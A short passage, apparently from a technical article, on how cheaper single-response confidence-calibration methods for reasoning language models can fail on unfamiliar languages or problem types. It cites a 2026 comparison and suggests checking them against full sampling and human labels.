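Other single-response methods can also fail on unfamiliar data. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) compares several of them across languages and subjects. The version with a learned first stage had a calibration error of 0.08 on new languages, compared with 0.14 for plain token probabilities. Another version was well calibrated on familiar data but did worse than plain token probabilities on new kinds of maths problem. A team that uses a substitute that takes less compute can run full sampling on a small random share of prompts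 to check that the two methods still agree, and have people label some of the same answers.
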